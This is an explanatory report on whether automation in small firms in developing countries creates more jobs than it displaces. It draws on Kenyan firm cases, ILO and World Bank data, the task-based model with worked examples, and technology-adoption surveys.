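# Does automation in developing-country small firms create more jobs than it displaces?

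## Small firms, automation and what counts as a job created

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that workers did before. When a small firm in a developing country automates, it needs fewer workers for each unit it makes, but it may also sell more units and hire. Economists disagree about which effect is usually larger, partly because most of the good evidence comes from large factories, and partly because they count different people's jobs.

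If the owner of a furniture workshop with ten workers buys an automated cutter, one prediction is that the machine will do the sawing of two carpenters, so the owner will need two fewer. The other is that cheaper, more exact furniture will win orders, and the workshop will need people to sand, paint, pack and deliver it.

Funkidz, a Kenyan maker of children's furniture, is about that size and did buy the cutter. *Using digital technology to become globally competitive* (Banga, 2018) describes how the cutter works. A designer sets the dimensions of each part in drawing software, a second program turns them into instructions, and the machine cuts the wood. Every copy is identical, so the furniture packs flat and is easy to ship. Costs fell, and within about five years the firm was exporting to Rwanda and Uganda, and then to the UK.

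Funkidz's headcount is harder to interpret. A Goldman Sachs profile of the founder reports growth from two employees to 23 in five years, after a loan paid for machines, new workers and a generator. How We Made It In Africa's *Kenyan sees gap for kids furniture* reports a staff of 30. The Kenya Association of Manufacturers' *How to Grow Manufacturing and Create Jobs in a Digital Economy* (2018) reports about ten. If the two undated profiles came first, Funkidz grew quickly and then shed more than half its workers, which would fit either prediction. The cutter may not have caused the fall, though, since a logging ban had raised the price of a plank from 42 to 96 shillings a foot by 2018.

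Megh Cushion Industries, a Nairobi maker of vehicle seats, increased its output from under 150 seats a month in 2000 to 1,500. Its staff fell from about 350 at the start of the 1990s to about 60 in the 2000s. The Kenya Association of Manufacturers attributes part of the fall to digital technology. But Kenya also relaxed its import controls in the 1990s, and local production of car parts dwindled. Megh's heavy spending on computer-controlled cutters and lasers came later, between 2009 and 2018, so most of the workers had probably left before the machines arrived.

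### A robot arm, a bookkeeping program and a messaging app

A computer-controlled cutter is automation, but it is not necessarily Industry 4.0. Industry 4.0 is the usual name for technologies that link machines, sensors, data and software in production, including robots, 3D printing and artificial intelligence (AI). Fox and Signé (2022), in *From subsistence to disruptive innovation*, prefer the term Fourth Industrial Revolution and also include cloud computing, blockchain, autonomous vehicles and nanotechnology. They assign personal computers and the internet to the previous wave. Panesar Interiors, a Kenyan furniture firm with 120 workers, has automated its cutting but is far from having a factory of connected machines, since it carries its cabinet designs to the cutters on a flash disk.

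Digital tools are general business technologies such as internet access, accounting software, mobile payments and online selling. Only some of them automate tasks, and whether they do matters for jobs.

- A robot arm that welds seat frames takes over a welder's task. It is automation, and it belongs to Industry 4.0. Megh has plans for one, at about $28,000, once it has more than 800 parts to weld.
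- A bookkeeping program adds up the day's sales and so takes over part of a clerk's work, or, in a very small firm, part of the owner's evening. It is a digital tool that automates.
- A messaging app through which the owner sends photographs of cots to a shopkeeper in Kampala takes over hardly anybody's task. If it brings in orders, the workshop needs more carpenters, and there is almost no displacement to set against them.

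A study that groups all three as "technology" and finds that adopters hire more may therefore be measuring the effect of the messaging app, and its result would be a poor guide to the effect of the robot arm. AI chatbots are hard to classify because the same program can draft a letter that a clerk would have written (automation) or give an owner advice that nobody was giving before (not automation).

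### Who works where

A small firm here means a business with 5 to 19 workers. The World Bank's Enterprise Surveys use the same range and cover formal firms with at least five workers. A microenterprise has fewer than five workers, often just the owner. Where a study uses a different cut-off, the text gives it.

Most people in poor countries work in neither a factory nor a small firm of this kind. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), almost 90 per cent of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half of all workers are self-employed. *Small Matters* (2019), by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, gives a finer breakdown. It draws on surveys of households and workers in 99 countries between 2009 and 2018, which reach people that surveys of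 registered firms miss.

| Share of employment (%) | Low income | Lower-middle income | Upper-middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, no employees | 53.5 | 61.2 | 15.8 | 11.4 |
| Businesses with 2–9 workers | 37.4 | 22.7 | 21.9 | 21.7 |
| Businesses with 10–49 workers | 3.0 | 6.5 | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Businesses with 50 or more | 6.1 | 9.6 | 43.7 | 42.4 |

Populous countries skew these averages. The self-employed make up 61 per cent of workers in lower-middle-income countries as a whole, but 45 per cent in the median country.

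The ILO's size bands do not match the 5-to-19-worker band, so its figures give only an upper limit on small firms' share of employment. Formal businesses with 2 to 49 workers account for 5.8 per cent of employment in low-income countries and 10.4 per cent in lower-middle-income ones, so formal firms with 5 to 19 workers must account for less. An earlier ILO estimate put their share at 22 per cent in the median low-income country, but it was based on the Enterprise Surveys, which leave out farms, unregistered businesses and firms with fewer than five workers. Even solid findings about small firms in those surveys describe the employers of only a small minority of workers.

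Most of these workers do informal work, which here means work in an unregistered business, or work without social insurance or a legal contract. This definition combines the ILO's separate categories of employment in the informal sector, which depends on the type of business, and informal employment, which depends on the terms of the job. A registered factory can therefore employ people informally. The informal sector alone employs 85 per cent of workers in low-income countries and 18 per cent in high-income ones.

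Not all these businesses are small firms that have yet to grow. The World Bank's *What Nepal's smallest businesses reveal* describes many informal microenterprises there as households coping with a shortage of decent wage jobs. Formal microenterprises in Nepal produce about six times as much per worker, but registration does not seem to be the cause, since 68 per cent of them were formal from the day they opened. Non-wage work is also more common among the poor. According to slides by the World Bank's chief economist (Gill 2026, *Opening Remarks*), about 70 per cent of the extreme poor are in non-wage work, compared with 24 per cent of people above the Bank's highest poverty line.

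When a furniture workshop hires an eleventh worker, that person was probably already working, perhaps selling vegetables or mending chairs at the roadside. The workshop has created a wage job, but the number of people working in the country may not have changed. The Bretton Woods Project's *What is a good job* (2026) makes the general point that many people in developing countries cannot afford to be unemployed, so it is more useful to ask what kind of work they have.

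### Whose jobs to count

The net employment effect of a machine is the number of jobs created minus the number lost. This figure means little unless we know where the jobs were counted. The four common choices are the firm that adopts the machine, its industry, its district, and the whole economy.

An invented example shows how far the counts can differ. Ten workshops in a town each employ ten people and sell 100 beds a month, so each bed takes 0.1 worker-months of labour. One workshop buys a cutter, which reduces the labour per bed to 0.06 worker-months. It lowers its price, doubles its sales to 200 beds and now needs 12 workers, two more than before.

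Suppose 80 of the adopting firm's 100 extra beds went to customers who would otherwise have bought from the other nine workshops. Those nine would now sell 820 beds and need 82 workers instead of 90. Even with the two jobs added at the adopting firm, the industry would have lost six jobs overall. To avoid a net loss of jobs, no more than 20 of the extra beds could replace rivals' sales, so at least 80 would have to be beds that nobody in the town would have sold at the old price.

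The two counts differ because the adopter makes each bed with less labour than the rival who used to make it. Each order that moves from the rival to the adopter therefore reduces the total amount of work, even while the adopter is hiring. If the adopter exports the extra beds to Kampala, Kenyan workshops need not lose any orders, and the carpenters who do lose work are Ugandan. The World Bank's 2026 report includes such shifts between firms, industries and countries among the indirect effects of AI on jobs.

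A district count includes everyone who works in the district, whatever the industry. A carpenter who loses a job and starts driving a delivery van in the same town stays in the count, and an extra worker hired by a local sawmill to supply the busier workshop is added to it. The count excludes workers at rival firms in the next district. An economy-wide count includes them, along with jobs gained or lost when lower prices change what households spend elsewhere. This count matters most for national policy but is the hardest to measure, because there is no second economy without the automation to compare it with.

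Comparisons between firms can also mislead, because they count rivals' job losses as part of the benefit of automation. In the example, employment rose by 20 per cent at the adopter and fell by about 9 per cent at its rivals. A researcher who compares the two groups finds a gap of about 29 percentage points in the adopter's favour, even though total employment in the industry fell.

### What a steady headcount can hide

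Even a correct count of jobs can hide most of what happened. New Wide Garments, a Taiwanese-owned exporter in Kenya with about 7,500 workers, introduced automated packing and some computer-controlled sewing with little net change in employment, according to the Kenya Association of Manufacturers. It retrained workers whose tasks were automated and moved them to other operations. At Megh, demand rose for high-skilled and low-skilled workers and fell for those in the middle.

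A wider comparison in the same report uses Enterprise Survey data on Kenyan manufacturers. Job growth between 2007 and 2013 did not differ significantly between firms with internet access and those without it, but the skilled share of the workforce was 13 percentage points higher in the connected firms. Comparing job growth alone would have missed this difference. Internet access may not have caused it, since firms with more skilled staff are also more likely to go online.

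Employment totals can also hide a shift from formal to informal work. The World Bank's *Future Jobs* (2025) estimates that between 2018 and 2022 robots helped create jobs for 2 million skilled formal workers in five Southeast Asian countries and displaced 1.4 million low-skilled formal workers. That is a net gain of 600,000 jobs, but the gains and losses fell on different people, and the report finds that new technologies pushed some less-skilled workers into the informal sector. A displaced machine operator who now sells food from a cart still counts as employed, but probably earns less and has no social insurance.

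### The main positions

Some economists expect productivity gains to outweigh displacement while a country is at an early stage of automation. Calì and Presidente, who studied Indonesian manufacturing from 2008 to 2015, argue that the first robots take over the tasks at which people have the least advantage, so each robot brings a large gain in output for the labour it replaces. *Future Jobs* similarly finds that in East Asia, gains in productivity and scale have outweighed displacement. The World Bank's press release for the report, *New technologies have boosted employment in East Asia and Pacific* (2025), says the gains have "largely offset" the displacement, which taken literally is a weaker claim.

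A second group expects imported labour-saving technology to block job growth. Diao, Ellis, McMillan and Rodrik argued this in a 2021 paper on firms in Tanzania and Ethiopia. Calì and Presidente cite their own results as a reason to doubt it.

Others think small firms adopt too little technology for it to create or displace many jobs. Fox and Signé think mass replacement of workers is less likely in Africa than in rich countries, because capital there costs more than labour and there is less industry to automate. The World Bank's *How new technologies are reshaping work in East Asia and Pacific* (2025) also notes that new technologies often pay only in higher-wage sectors and wealthier economies. Even New Wide, with a parent company to finance its machines, still cuts its cloth by hand, because a digital cutter for one product line costs about $55,000 and the factory has 13 lines. The argument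 is much weaker for software that runs on a phone the owner already has. In the World Bank's 2026 survey of six developing countries, about a fifth of formal firms had recently used an AI chatbot in their business.

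## How automation raises and lowers a firm's need for workers

In the example of the ten bed workshops, the firm that bought a cutter hired two people because its sales doubled, but that doubling was an assumption. A real firm's sales growth depends on how much the machine lowers the cost of making a bed, how much of that saving the firm passes on to customers, and how many more beds they buy at the lower price. Economists usually analyze these steps with the task-based model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed from earlier work by David Autor and others.

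### A workshop as a set of tasks

The task-based model treats a product as a set of tasks, each done by whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. Making a bed, for example, involves drawing it, buying timber, sawing, drilling, sanding, assembling, varnishing, packing and delivering. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of the model and the evidence for it, treats a machine as a perfect substitute for a person within one narrow task. An automated cutter can replace a carpenter in sawing bed rails, but not in varnishing them. Restrepo acknowledges that perfect substitution is a simplification, since some machines still need a person to tend them and some customers prefer to deal with a human being.

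When the cutter does the sawing, each bed takes less labour to make, which is called the displacement effect. If cheaper beds sell better, the firm hires more people for the tasks the cutter does not do, which is the productivity effect. The technology may also create new tasks, such as drawing custom designs in the cutter's software. The extra work for people in these tasks is the reinstatement effect.

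Not all studies use these terms the same way. *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy* (Arias, César and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots in Viet Nam, uses "reinstatement" for the hiring that follows from lower prices, which this report calls the productivity effect. *Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022), a review of 127 studies of industrialised economies, uses it for jobs tied directly to a new technology, including jobs at the firms that supply it. A claim that reinstatement outweighed displacement can therefore mean different things.

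Some new machines don't displace any workers. If the workshop replaces a diesel engine with a cheaper electric motor, workers keep all their tasks and only the cost falls. Restrepo therefore distinguishes such improvements from automation.

In the model, automation always lowers workers' share of value added, but it can raise or lower the number of workers. New tasks for workers raise both. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to American industries in a 2019 article and attributed three decades of slowing employment growth to faster displacement of workers by automation, weaker reinstatement of workers through new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

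### How much more the firm has to sell

Suppose automation cuts the labour needed for each unit by a share *s* and lowers the unit cost, including the cost of the machine, by a share *g*. Suppose also that the price falls by the same percentage as the unit cost, and that the price elasticity of demand is a constant, *e*. For small changes, a 1 per cent fall in price raises the number of units sold by about *e* per cent.

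Labour per unit is now (1 − s) times what it was. The price is (1 − g) times what it was, and with a constant elasticity this multiplies sales by (1 − g)^(−e). Employment is labour per unit times the number of units sold, so:

new employment = old employment × (1 − s) × (1 − g)^(−e)

Employment rises only if the last two terms multiply to more than one. Taking logarithms gives the condition:

e > ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − g)

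Suppose a workshop has ten workers and each unit costs 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is timber, power, rent and other inputs. A machine that replaces a fifth of the labour saves 12 per unit in wages but costs 4 per unit, so the unit cost falls by 8 per cent. The threshold for *e* is then ln 0.8 / ln 0.92, or about 2.7.

At its old level of sales the shop would need eight workers, so it has to sell 25 per cent more to keep all ten. If *e* is 1.5, sales rise by only 13 per cent and the shop ends with 9.1 workers. If *e* is 4, sales rise by 40 per cent and it ends with 11.2. A tenth of a worker is about half a day's work a week. In a shop this small, the labour the machine frees may not add up to whole jobs. If five carpenters each spent two-fifths of the day at the saw, the owner has no obvious person to dismiss, and may have them all do more sanding or accept some idle hours.

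Automation can raise a firm's revenue while reducing its employment, so higher sales alone don't show that an automated firm has hired. With an elasticity of 1.5, the shop's revenue rises by 4 per cent while its employment falls by 9 per cent. With an elasticity of 4, revenue rises by 28 per cent and employment by 12 per cent. Restrepo derives the general result that employment at an automating firm grows more slowly than sales, and may fall while sales rise.

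Restrepo also reports a real case in which sales grew almost enough to make up for the labour saved. Boustan and colleagues studied how computer-controlled machine tools, the metalworking counterparts of the furniture cutter, spread through American manufacturing between 1960 and 2010. Where the share of imported computer-controlled tools rose by 10 percentage points, an industry's output rose by 24 per cent and its employment fell by 4 per cent, although the employment estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Labour per unit fell by roughly a fifth, as in the example. These figures cover whole industries, so they are weak evidence of how a ten-person shop would have fared.

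Restrepo's formula for a firm's employment matches the one above when the changes are small and each product needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a bed needs four legs however cheap sawing becomes. Some firms can instead do more of the cheaper task and less of the manual one, as when a workshop replaces hand-carved headboards with machine-cut ones. Employment then falls further for any given drop in cost.

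### What cheap labour does to the threshold

If the wage is halved, wages are 30 per unit and other costs are still 40, so a unit costs 70. The machine takes over the same fifth of the labour but saves only 6, and it still costs 4 because machine prices do not fall with local wages. The net saving is 2, or 2.9 per cent of the unit cost, and the threshold elasticity rises to about 7.7. With an elasticity of 4, the shop ends with 9.0 workers, compared with 11.2 at the higher wage.

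In Restrepo's breakdown, the fall in unit cost equals labour's share of costs multiplied by the share of labour displaced and the proportion saved on each automated task. In the first shop that is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.67, or 8 per cent. In the low-wage shop it is 0.43 × 0.2 × 0.33, or 2.9 per cent. When labour is cheap, wages are a smaller part of the price, so saving on them lowers it less. The machine's cost is also closer to that of the worker it replaces. Both shops displace the same share of labour, so workers in the low-wage shop lose as much work per unit for about a third of the price cut.

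For small changes, the threshold is roughly *s* divided by *g*, and the share of labour displaced cancels out. A machine that replaced twice as many hours of labour at the same saving per hour would have about the same threshold. It would make the gain or loss in jobs larger, but would not change whether the firm gained or lost jobs.

Halving the wage also gives the owner less reason to buy the machine, since the net saving drops from 8 per unit to 2. If wages fell by another third, to 20 per unit, the machine would save exactly what it cost, and the owner would have no reason to buy it. Where labour is cheap, workers therefore continue to do many tasks by hand, but when an owner does automate to save wages, the productivity effect is likely to be weak.

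### Where elastic demand comes from

A threshold of 2.7 is well above the threshold of 1 in the simplest version of the theory. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) assumes that labour is the only cost and that competition holds the price down to that cost. Cutting labour per unit by a fifth then cuts the price by a fifth, so *s* equals *g* and the threshold is 1. In a real workshop, the price also has to cover timber, rent and the machine, so the same labour saving lowers the price by less than a fifth, and sales have to respond more strongly.

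Bessen uses this model to explain the history of the American textile, steel and car industries. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Later, employment fell as productivity kept rising. American producers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of that loss.

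According to Bessen, demand for cloth was elastic while cloth was expensive and most people owned little of it, and it stopped being elastic once they had enough. Suppose, for example, that 100 families might each buy one cot, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from nothing to $100. At a price of $80, 20 families buy, and a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by 4 per cent. At $50, half the families buy, and the same cut raises sales by 1 per cent. At $20, only 20 families are still without a cot, and the cut raises sales by just 0.25 per cent.

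If the ten-worker shop were the only seller in this market, its machine would add jobs only if fewer than about a quarter of the families already bought cots. The elasticity falls as the price falls, so treating *e* as constant in the formula is a fair approximation for a price cut of a few per cent but not for a very large one.

Demand could also grow in poor countries, where many households cannot yet afford manufactured furniture. But Bessen's evidence comes from industries that grew over a century or more, when domestic mills made the cheaper cloth. In a Kenyan town, cheap imported furniture may reach most of those households before any local workshop automates.

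An individual workshop usually faces more elastic demand than its industry does, because some of its new customers come from competitors. Restrepo therefore warns against using firms' elasticities to predict how automation affects employment across an economy. Exporters may face very elastic demand, since a few hundred extra beds are a tiny share of a large foreign market. Arias and colleagues suggest elastic export demand as one reason robots and jobs grew together in Viet Nam. The same machine could therefore increase employment at a firm that exports and reduce it at one that sells to a single town.

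### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how the ten-worker example changes when the machine, the owner or the surroundings differ from those in the original case.

| Change to the example | Fall in price | Threshold for *e* | Workers if *e* = 1.5 | Workers if *e* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 2.7 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| Wage halved | 2.9% | 7.7 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Owner keeps half the saving | 4% | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
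| Owner keeps all the saving | 0 | none | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Tool brings 15% more orders and saves no labour | 0 | none | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Machine also saves 4 of timber per unit | 12% | 1.7 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Same timber saving, wage halved | 8.6% | 2.5 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Output can grow by 10% at most | 8% or less | none | 8.8 | 8.8 |

**The owner may keep the saving.** Hötte and colleagues note that firms may not pass savings on to customers where competition is weak. The only furniture maker in a remote district, for example, faces little competition. If the owner doesn't lower the price, sales stay the same and the shop needs eight workers instead of ten, however elastic demand is. With an elasticity of 4, the owner would have to pass on about two-thirds of the saving to keep ten people busy.

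Some evidence from Indonesia suggests that plants pass only part of their cost savings on to customers. Calì and Presidente (2021), in *Automation and Manufacturing Performance in a Developing Country*, found that exposure to robots between 2008 and 2015 lowered plants' marginal costs but raised their markups, meaning the margin between price and marginal cost. They think the plants had moved to better products. That would be less worrying for jobs than if owners had kept the savings on their old products, because customers may buy more of a better product even if it is not cheaper. The plants all had at least 20 workers, and a small workshop with many rivals nearby may have less freedom to set its prices. Profit can also lead to hiring later. An owner who cannot get a loan may put the savings towards a second workbench or a delivery van, and hire people a year or two after the machine arrives.

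A messaging app that brings in 15 per cent more orders without saving labour raises employment from 10 workers to 11.5, which is more than the cutter does even when demand is very elastic. If a shop with a demand elasticity of 1.5 adopts both, it ends up with 10.4 workers. The cutter alone would have reduced employment to 9.1, so a study that grouped the two together would miss the cutter's effect.

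Hötte and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review. In the studies that used innovation surveys, new products mostly created jobs, while new production processes had mixed effects. However, the review counts studies for and against each effect, so it shows the direction of the effects but not their size. It also covers only industrialised economies.

**The machine saves materials or improves the product.** A cutter that plans the layout of parts may waste less timber. If that saves another 4 per unit, the threshold falls from 2.7 to 1.7 in the original shop and from 7.7 to 2.5 in the low-wage shop. When wages are low, a machine saves little on labour, so any substantial price cut must come from other savings, such as less timber, fuel or spoiled work.

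Better quality can raise sales at the old price, and Bessen notes that customisation and faster delivery can too. Funkidz's identical, flat-packing parts, for example, helped it to export. In the original shop with an elasticity of 1.5, better quality would have to bring in about 10 per cent more orders, on top of those from the lower price, to restore ten jobs. The low-wage shop would need about 20 per cent more.

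**The firm cannot expand.** To sell 25 per cent more beds, the owner has to buy 25 per cent more timber before most customers have paid. The shop also needs space for the extra beds while the varnish dries, and enough hours of electricity to make them. If credit, space or power limits the increase in output to 10 per cent, the shop ends up with 8.8 workers, even if customers would have bought 40 per cent more.

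A limit on output also gives the owner less reason to lower the price. An owner who can already sell everything the shop can make will keep the saving as profit. Better access to customers would not help this shop much, but a loan for timber might. Sometimes the machine itself removes the limit. If the shop was turning orders away because sawing was too slow, the cutter lets it accept them, and sales can grow without a price cut.

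**The machine needs an operator.** Suppose that loading and programming the cutter takes half of one worker's time. The net labour saving is then 15 per cent instead of 20, and the unit cost falls by 5 per cent instead of 8. With an elasticity of 1.5, the shop ends with 9.2 workers, slightly more than if the machine needed no operator. With an elasticity of 4, it ends with 10.4, fewer than the 11.2 in the original case. The operator's wage raises the price, and if demand is elastic enough, the lost sales remove more work than the job adds. Custom design work can avoid this loss if customers value it enough to place extra orders.

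### Are the first machines the best ones?

Economists can use the same task-based model and still disagree about whether early automation will add or remove jobs. They differ mainly on how large *g* is when a firm or country has just begun to automate.

Calì and Presidente expect the savings from a firm's first machines to be large, since these machines take over the tasks that people do worst, which in their model are the routine ones. Later machines each save less because they take over more sophisticated tasks, which people do relatively well. The range of tasks left for people also shrinks, so it becomes harder to put displaced workers to good use. The effect on employment therefore starts out positive and becomes less so as the firm automates further.

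Both parts of this argument apply if the original ten-worker shop buys a sanding machine after installing its cutter. Sanding also uses 12 of labour per unit, but the machine works poorly on curved pieces and costs 10 per unit. The unit cost therefore falls only from 92 to 90, or about 2 per cent. The machine removes a quarter of the remaining labour, because labour cost had already fallen to 48 per unit. The threshold elasticity is about 13. With an elasticity of 4, the cutter raised employment from 10 to 11.2, and the sander lowers it to 9.1.

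The opposing argument relies on what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, which are good enough to replace workers but lower costs only a little. Restrepo expects large savings when a machine is highly productive and the skills it replaces are scarce, and small savings otherwise. In his model, automation that brings small savings reduces the pay and employment of displaced workers only when they cannot move easily into other tasks. The cutter in the low-wage shop is a so-so technology because it takes over the work of two people in ten but lowers the price by only about 3 per cent.

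An owner may still buy such a machine, because any saving justifies the purchase. With a tax break or a subsidised loan, the owner may gain even from a machine that costs more than the labour it replaces. The price then falls only because taxpayers cover part of the machine's cost.

The optimistic argument depends on firms automating the tasks with the biggest savings first, and on people being so much worse than machines at those tasks that low wages do not close the gap. The second condition is most plausible where even a large number of low-paid workers would not do the job well, such as cutting hundreds of parts to the same millimetre. The pessimistic argument depends on machines costing about as much in Nairobi as in Stuttgart while labour costs far less in Nairobi, so firms that automate there gain little.

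Both arguments could be right, because the one about diminishing returns concerns how *g* changes as a firm automates more tasks, and the one about so-so technology concerns how large *g* is at a given wage. In the low-wage shop, the cutter is the better machine, and the owner would not buy the sander because it costs 10 and would replace only 6 of labour. This shop is at the start of automation, where returns should be highest, yet even its best machine reduces employment unless the elasticity is above 7.7.

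To tell the arguments apart, researchers would need to vary wages and the level of automation separately. If returns diminish, a new machine should raise employment less at firms that have already automated a lot than at less automated firms paying similar wages. Calì and Presidente report evidence of this kind from Indonesian plants in *Robots For Economic Development*. If so-so technology is the problem, a new machine should do more harm to employment where wages are lower, among firms with similar amounts of automation.

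Comparisons between rich and poor countries mix the effects of robot numbers and wages, because rich countries have more robots and higher wages. Calì and Presidente find that robots were associated with lower manufacturing employment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and with higher employment elsewhere. If so-so technology were the only factor, the pattern would be reversed. But the pattern does not prove that the first robots brought the largest savings, since robots in poorer countries may have gone to exporters with very elastic demand.

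A more direct test would measure the wages a machine saves per unit, the machine's cost per unit, and the price before and after automation. Many researchers instead use sales per worker to measure productivity, which would be misleading here. Sales per worker rise by 15 per cent after automation in the original shop and by 21 per cent in the low-wage shop, even though the machine saves far less in the low-wage shop. The rise is larger there because the price has hardly fallen. Restrepo makes the general point that when a firm's sales per worker rise relative to those of a competitor paying the same wages, the firm has come to rely more on machines or skilled staff, and may be no more productive than before.

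## What small firms adopt and when a machine pays

Few small firms own anything like the computer-controlled cutter in these examples. The most detailed evidence on what firms use comes from the World Bank's Firm-level Adoption of Technology survey, described in *Bridging the Technological Divide* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2022). Between 2019 and 2021, interviewers reached more than 13,000 establishments in 11 countries: Bangladesh, Brazil (one state), Burkina Faso, Ghana, India (two states), Kenya, Malawi, Poland, Senegal, South Korea and Viet Nam. Every establishment had at least five workers, and the survey's smallest size band is 5 to 19.

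The World Bank survey divides a firm's work into business functions, such as bookkeeping, selling, sewing or cooking, and lists the methods available for each, from the simplest to the most advanced. The firm reports which methods it uses and which it uses most. For cutting cloth, it can choose from cutting by hand, with a manually operated machine, a semi-automatic machine, a computer-controlled machine, or a computer-controlled laser. Most earlier surveys asked whether a firm had a computer or an internet connection.

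The researchers turn each method's rank into a score from 1 to 5:

score = 1 + 4 × (rank − 1) / (highest rank − 1)

A tailor who cuts by hand scores 1 for cutting, and one who mostly uses a semi-automatic machine scores 3. The firm's overall score is its average across functions. The formula makes the strong assumption that every step up the list is equal. *Technology Sophistication Across Establishments* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2025) tested this assumption against separate estimates of how productive each method is in 18 functions and found a close match.

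The 2022 book places the technology frontier at an average score above 3.5, roughly where a firm uses digital technology for most functions. The average firm falls well short of that in every country, including South Korea. Manufacturers' main production methods are mostly simple ones:

| Main method of making the product | Share of manufacturers (%) |
|---|---|
| By hand | 29.1 |
| Machines that a worker operates | 54.2 |
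| Computer-controlled machines | 14.7 |
| Robots | 1.0 |
| 3D printing and other methods | 1.0 |

These averages probably overstate how automated developing countries are, because South Korea and Poland account for about 60 per cent of the establishments the survey represents. Hand production is likely to be more common in the other nine countries. Small firms also use simpler methods, on average, than larger ones.

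The adoption gap between small and large firms is much narrower for online payment than for enterprise resource planning, software that links a company's accounts, stock and payroll. Price is one likely reason. Cirera and colleagues report that a spreadsheet package costs $12 to $18 per user per month, and an enterprise planning system more than $1,700.

Firms also leave much of their best equipment underused. The 2025 paper covers a larger round of the survey, with 21,055 establishments in 15 countries between 2019 and 2023. In 63 per cent of cases where a firm had several methods for a function, it mostly used one that was not its most advanced. Among Indian food processors, for example, operator-controlled machines were the most advanced production method at 65 per cent of firms but the main method at only 35 per cent. The gap was no smaller where firms had owned the better technology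 for longer, so they were not just taking time to learn it. A machine that stands idle most of the week replaces little labour, so a count of machines will overstate how much work firms have automated.

### Why firms rarely skip stages

Many poor countries adopted mobile phones without first building large landline networks. Economists call this leapfrogging, and it raises the hope that small firms could go straight from hand tools to robots. Brookings' *Leapfrogging is rare*, by the survey's designers, argues that phones are an exception. Small firms are almost as likely as large ones to use mobile phones for business, but much less likely to use advanced methods for designing clothes or choosing what to stock in a shop.

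The 2022 survey recorded each firm only once, so the researchers treated large firms as early adopters and small firms as late ones. This weakens the comparison, because a six-person workshop without a robot may not be a late adopter; a robot may simply never pay for itself at that size.

The 2025 paper has evidence that does not depend on this assumption. Firms used several methods in 63 per cent of business functions, and the simplest was among them 70 per cent of the time. In the other 37 per cent they used only one method, which was the simplest about half the time. Firms therefore did not use the simplest method in a little over a third of functions, and some of these firms may have worked up to the better method one stage at a time. Firms often seem to add new methods to old ones, as when a workshop buys a power saw and keeps its handsaws.

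Firms sometimes skip a middle stage. In 25 per cent of the functions where firms used more than one method, they used two methods but none of those ranked between them, as when a shop takes cash and online payments but not the methods in between. The share was 17 per cent for industry-specific functions, such as sewing, and 48 per cent for payments. Skipping stages therefore seems uncommon in production work but more common in services that run on a phone. A phone works without a landline, while advanced production technology usually comes in an expensive machine that needs reliable power and a trained operator.

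Artificial intelligence could follow either pattern. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) finds that AI is spreading faster in developing countries than earlier technologies did, partly because it runs on devices people already have, but that these countries use it less intensively than advanced economies do. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, finds a similar split for older technologies. The delay before countries adopt a new technology fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000, but developing economies still use technologies only 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones, although the gap seems to be closing for those invented since 2000. A workshop can therefore adopt a chatbot long before a robot and still use it for little of its work.

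### Why a machine pays at 200 hours a month but not at 40

Most of a machine's cost is the same each month whether it runs or not, so its cost per unit depends on how much the owner can use it. The earlier examples left this out by assuming a constant cost per unit.

Suppose a cutting machine costs $6,000 and lasts five years. The owner borrows the full price at 2 per cent interest a month and repays about $173 a month over the five years. The machine cuts in one hour what a carpenter would cut by hand in three. One worker has to tend it, so each machine hour saves two hours of labour. Carpenters earn $1 an hour, and electricity, blades and routine repairs cost 50 cents per machine hour.

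| Per month | 200 hours of use | 40 hours of use |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saved | 400 hours | 80 hours |
| Wages saved | $400 | $80 |
| Electricity, blades and repairs | $100 | $20 |
| Loan payment | $173 | $173 |
| Gain or loss | +$127 | −$113 |

The machine breaks even at about 115 hours of use a month. If each worker's share of the orders needs 20 hours of machine cutting a month, a ten-person shop has 200 hours of work for the machine and a two-person shop has 40. Buying it is worthwhile for the larger shop but not the smaller one, even though they pay the same wages and make the same furniture. A shop needs about six people to break even.

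The result for the two-person shop may be worse than the table shows. The 80 hours saved are worth $80 only if the owner pays for fewer hours or can sell what the carpenters make in the extra time. If the second worker is the owner's brother and has nothing else to do, the machine saves no wages. But a shop that turns away orders because cutting is too slow could gain more than the wages saved.

Low wages weaken the case for this machine too. At 50 cents an hour, it would have to run 345 hours a month to break even, and even the ten-person shop would lose $73. Higher wages should make firms more likely to automate. In *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China* (2021), Fan, Hu and Tang used customs records to see which manufacturers imported robots, and found that firms were more likely to do so where the minimum wage rose more between 2008 and 2012. Local officials may have raised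 minimum wages most where business was booming, and strong business could also have led firms to buy robots. The study covers larger manufacturers, and a workshop with 40 hours of cutting would still have little reason to automate after a modest pay rise.

Expensive credit can make the machine unprofitable for the larger shop too. At 5 per cent interest a month, the loan payment rises to $317 and the ten-person shop loses $17.

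Power cuts reduce the hours a machine can run but not the loan payment. If the electricity is off for a fifth of the planned hours and the carpenters cut by hand, the ten-person shop's monthly gain falls from $127 to $67. A generator would avoid the lost hours but add the cost of fuel. In the 2022 survey, all but a small share of firms reported power cuts, and small firms were much less likely than large ones to have a generator. Breakdowns also stop the machine but not the loan payment. Two weeks waiting for a spare part would cost the ten-person shop $150, more than it gains from the machine in a normal month.

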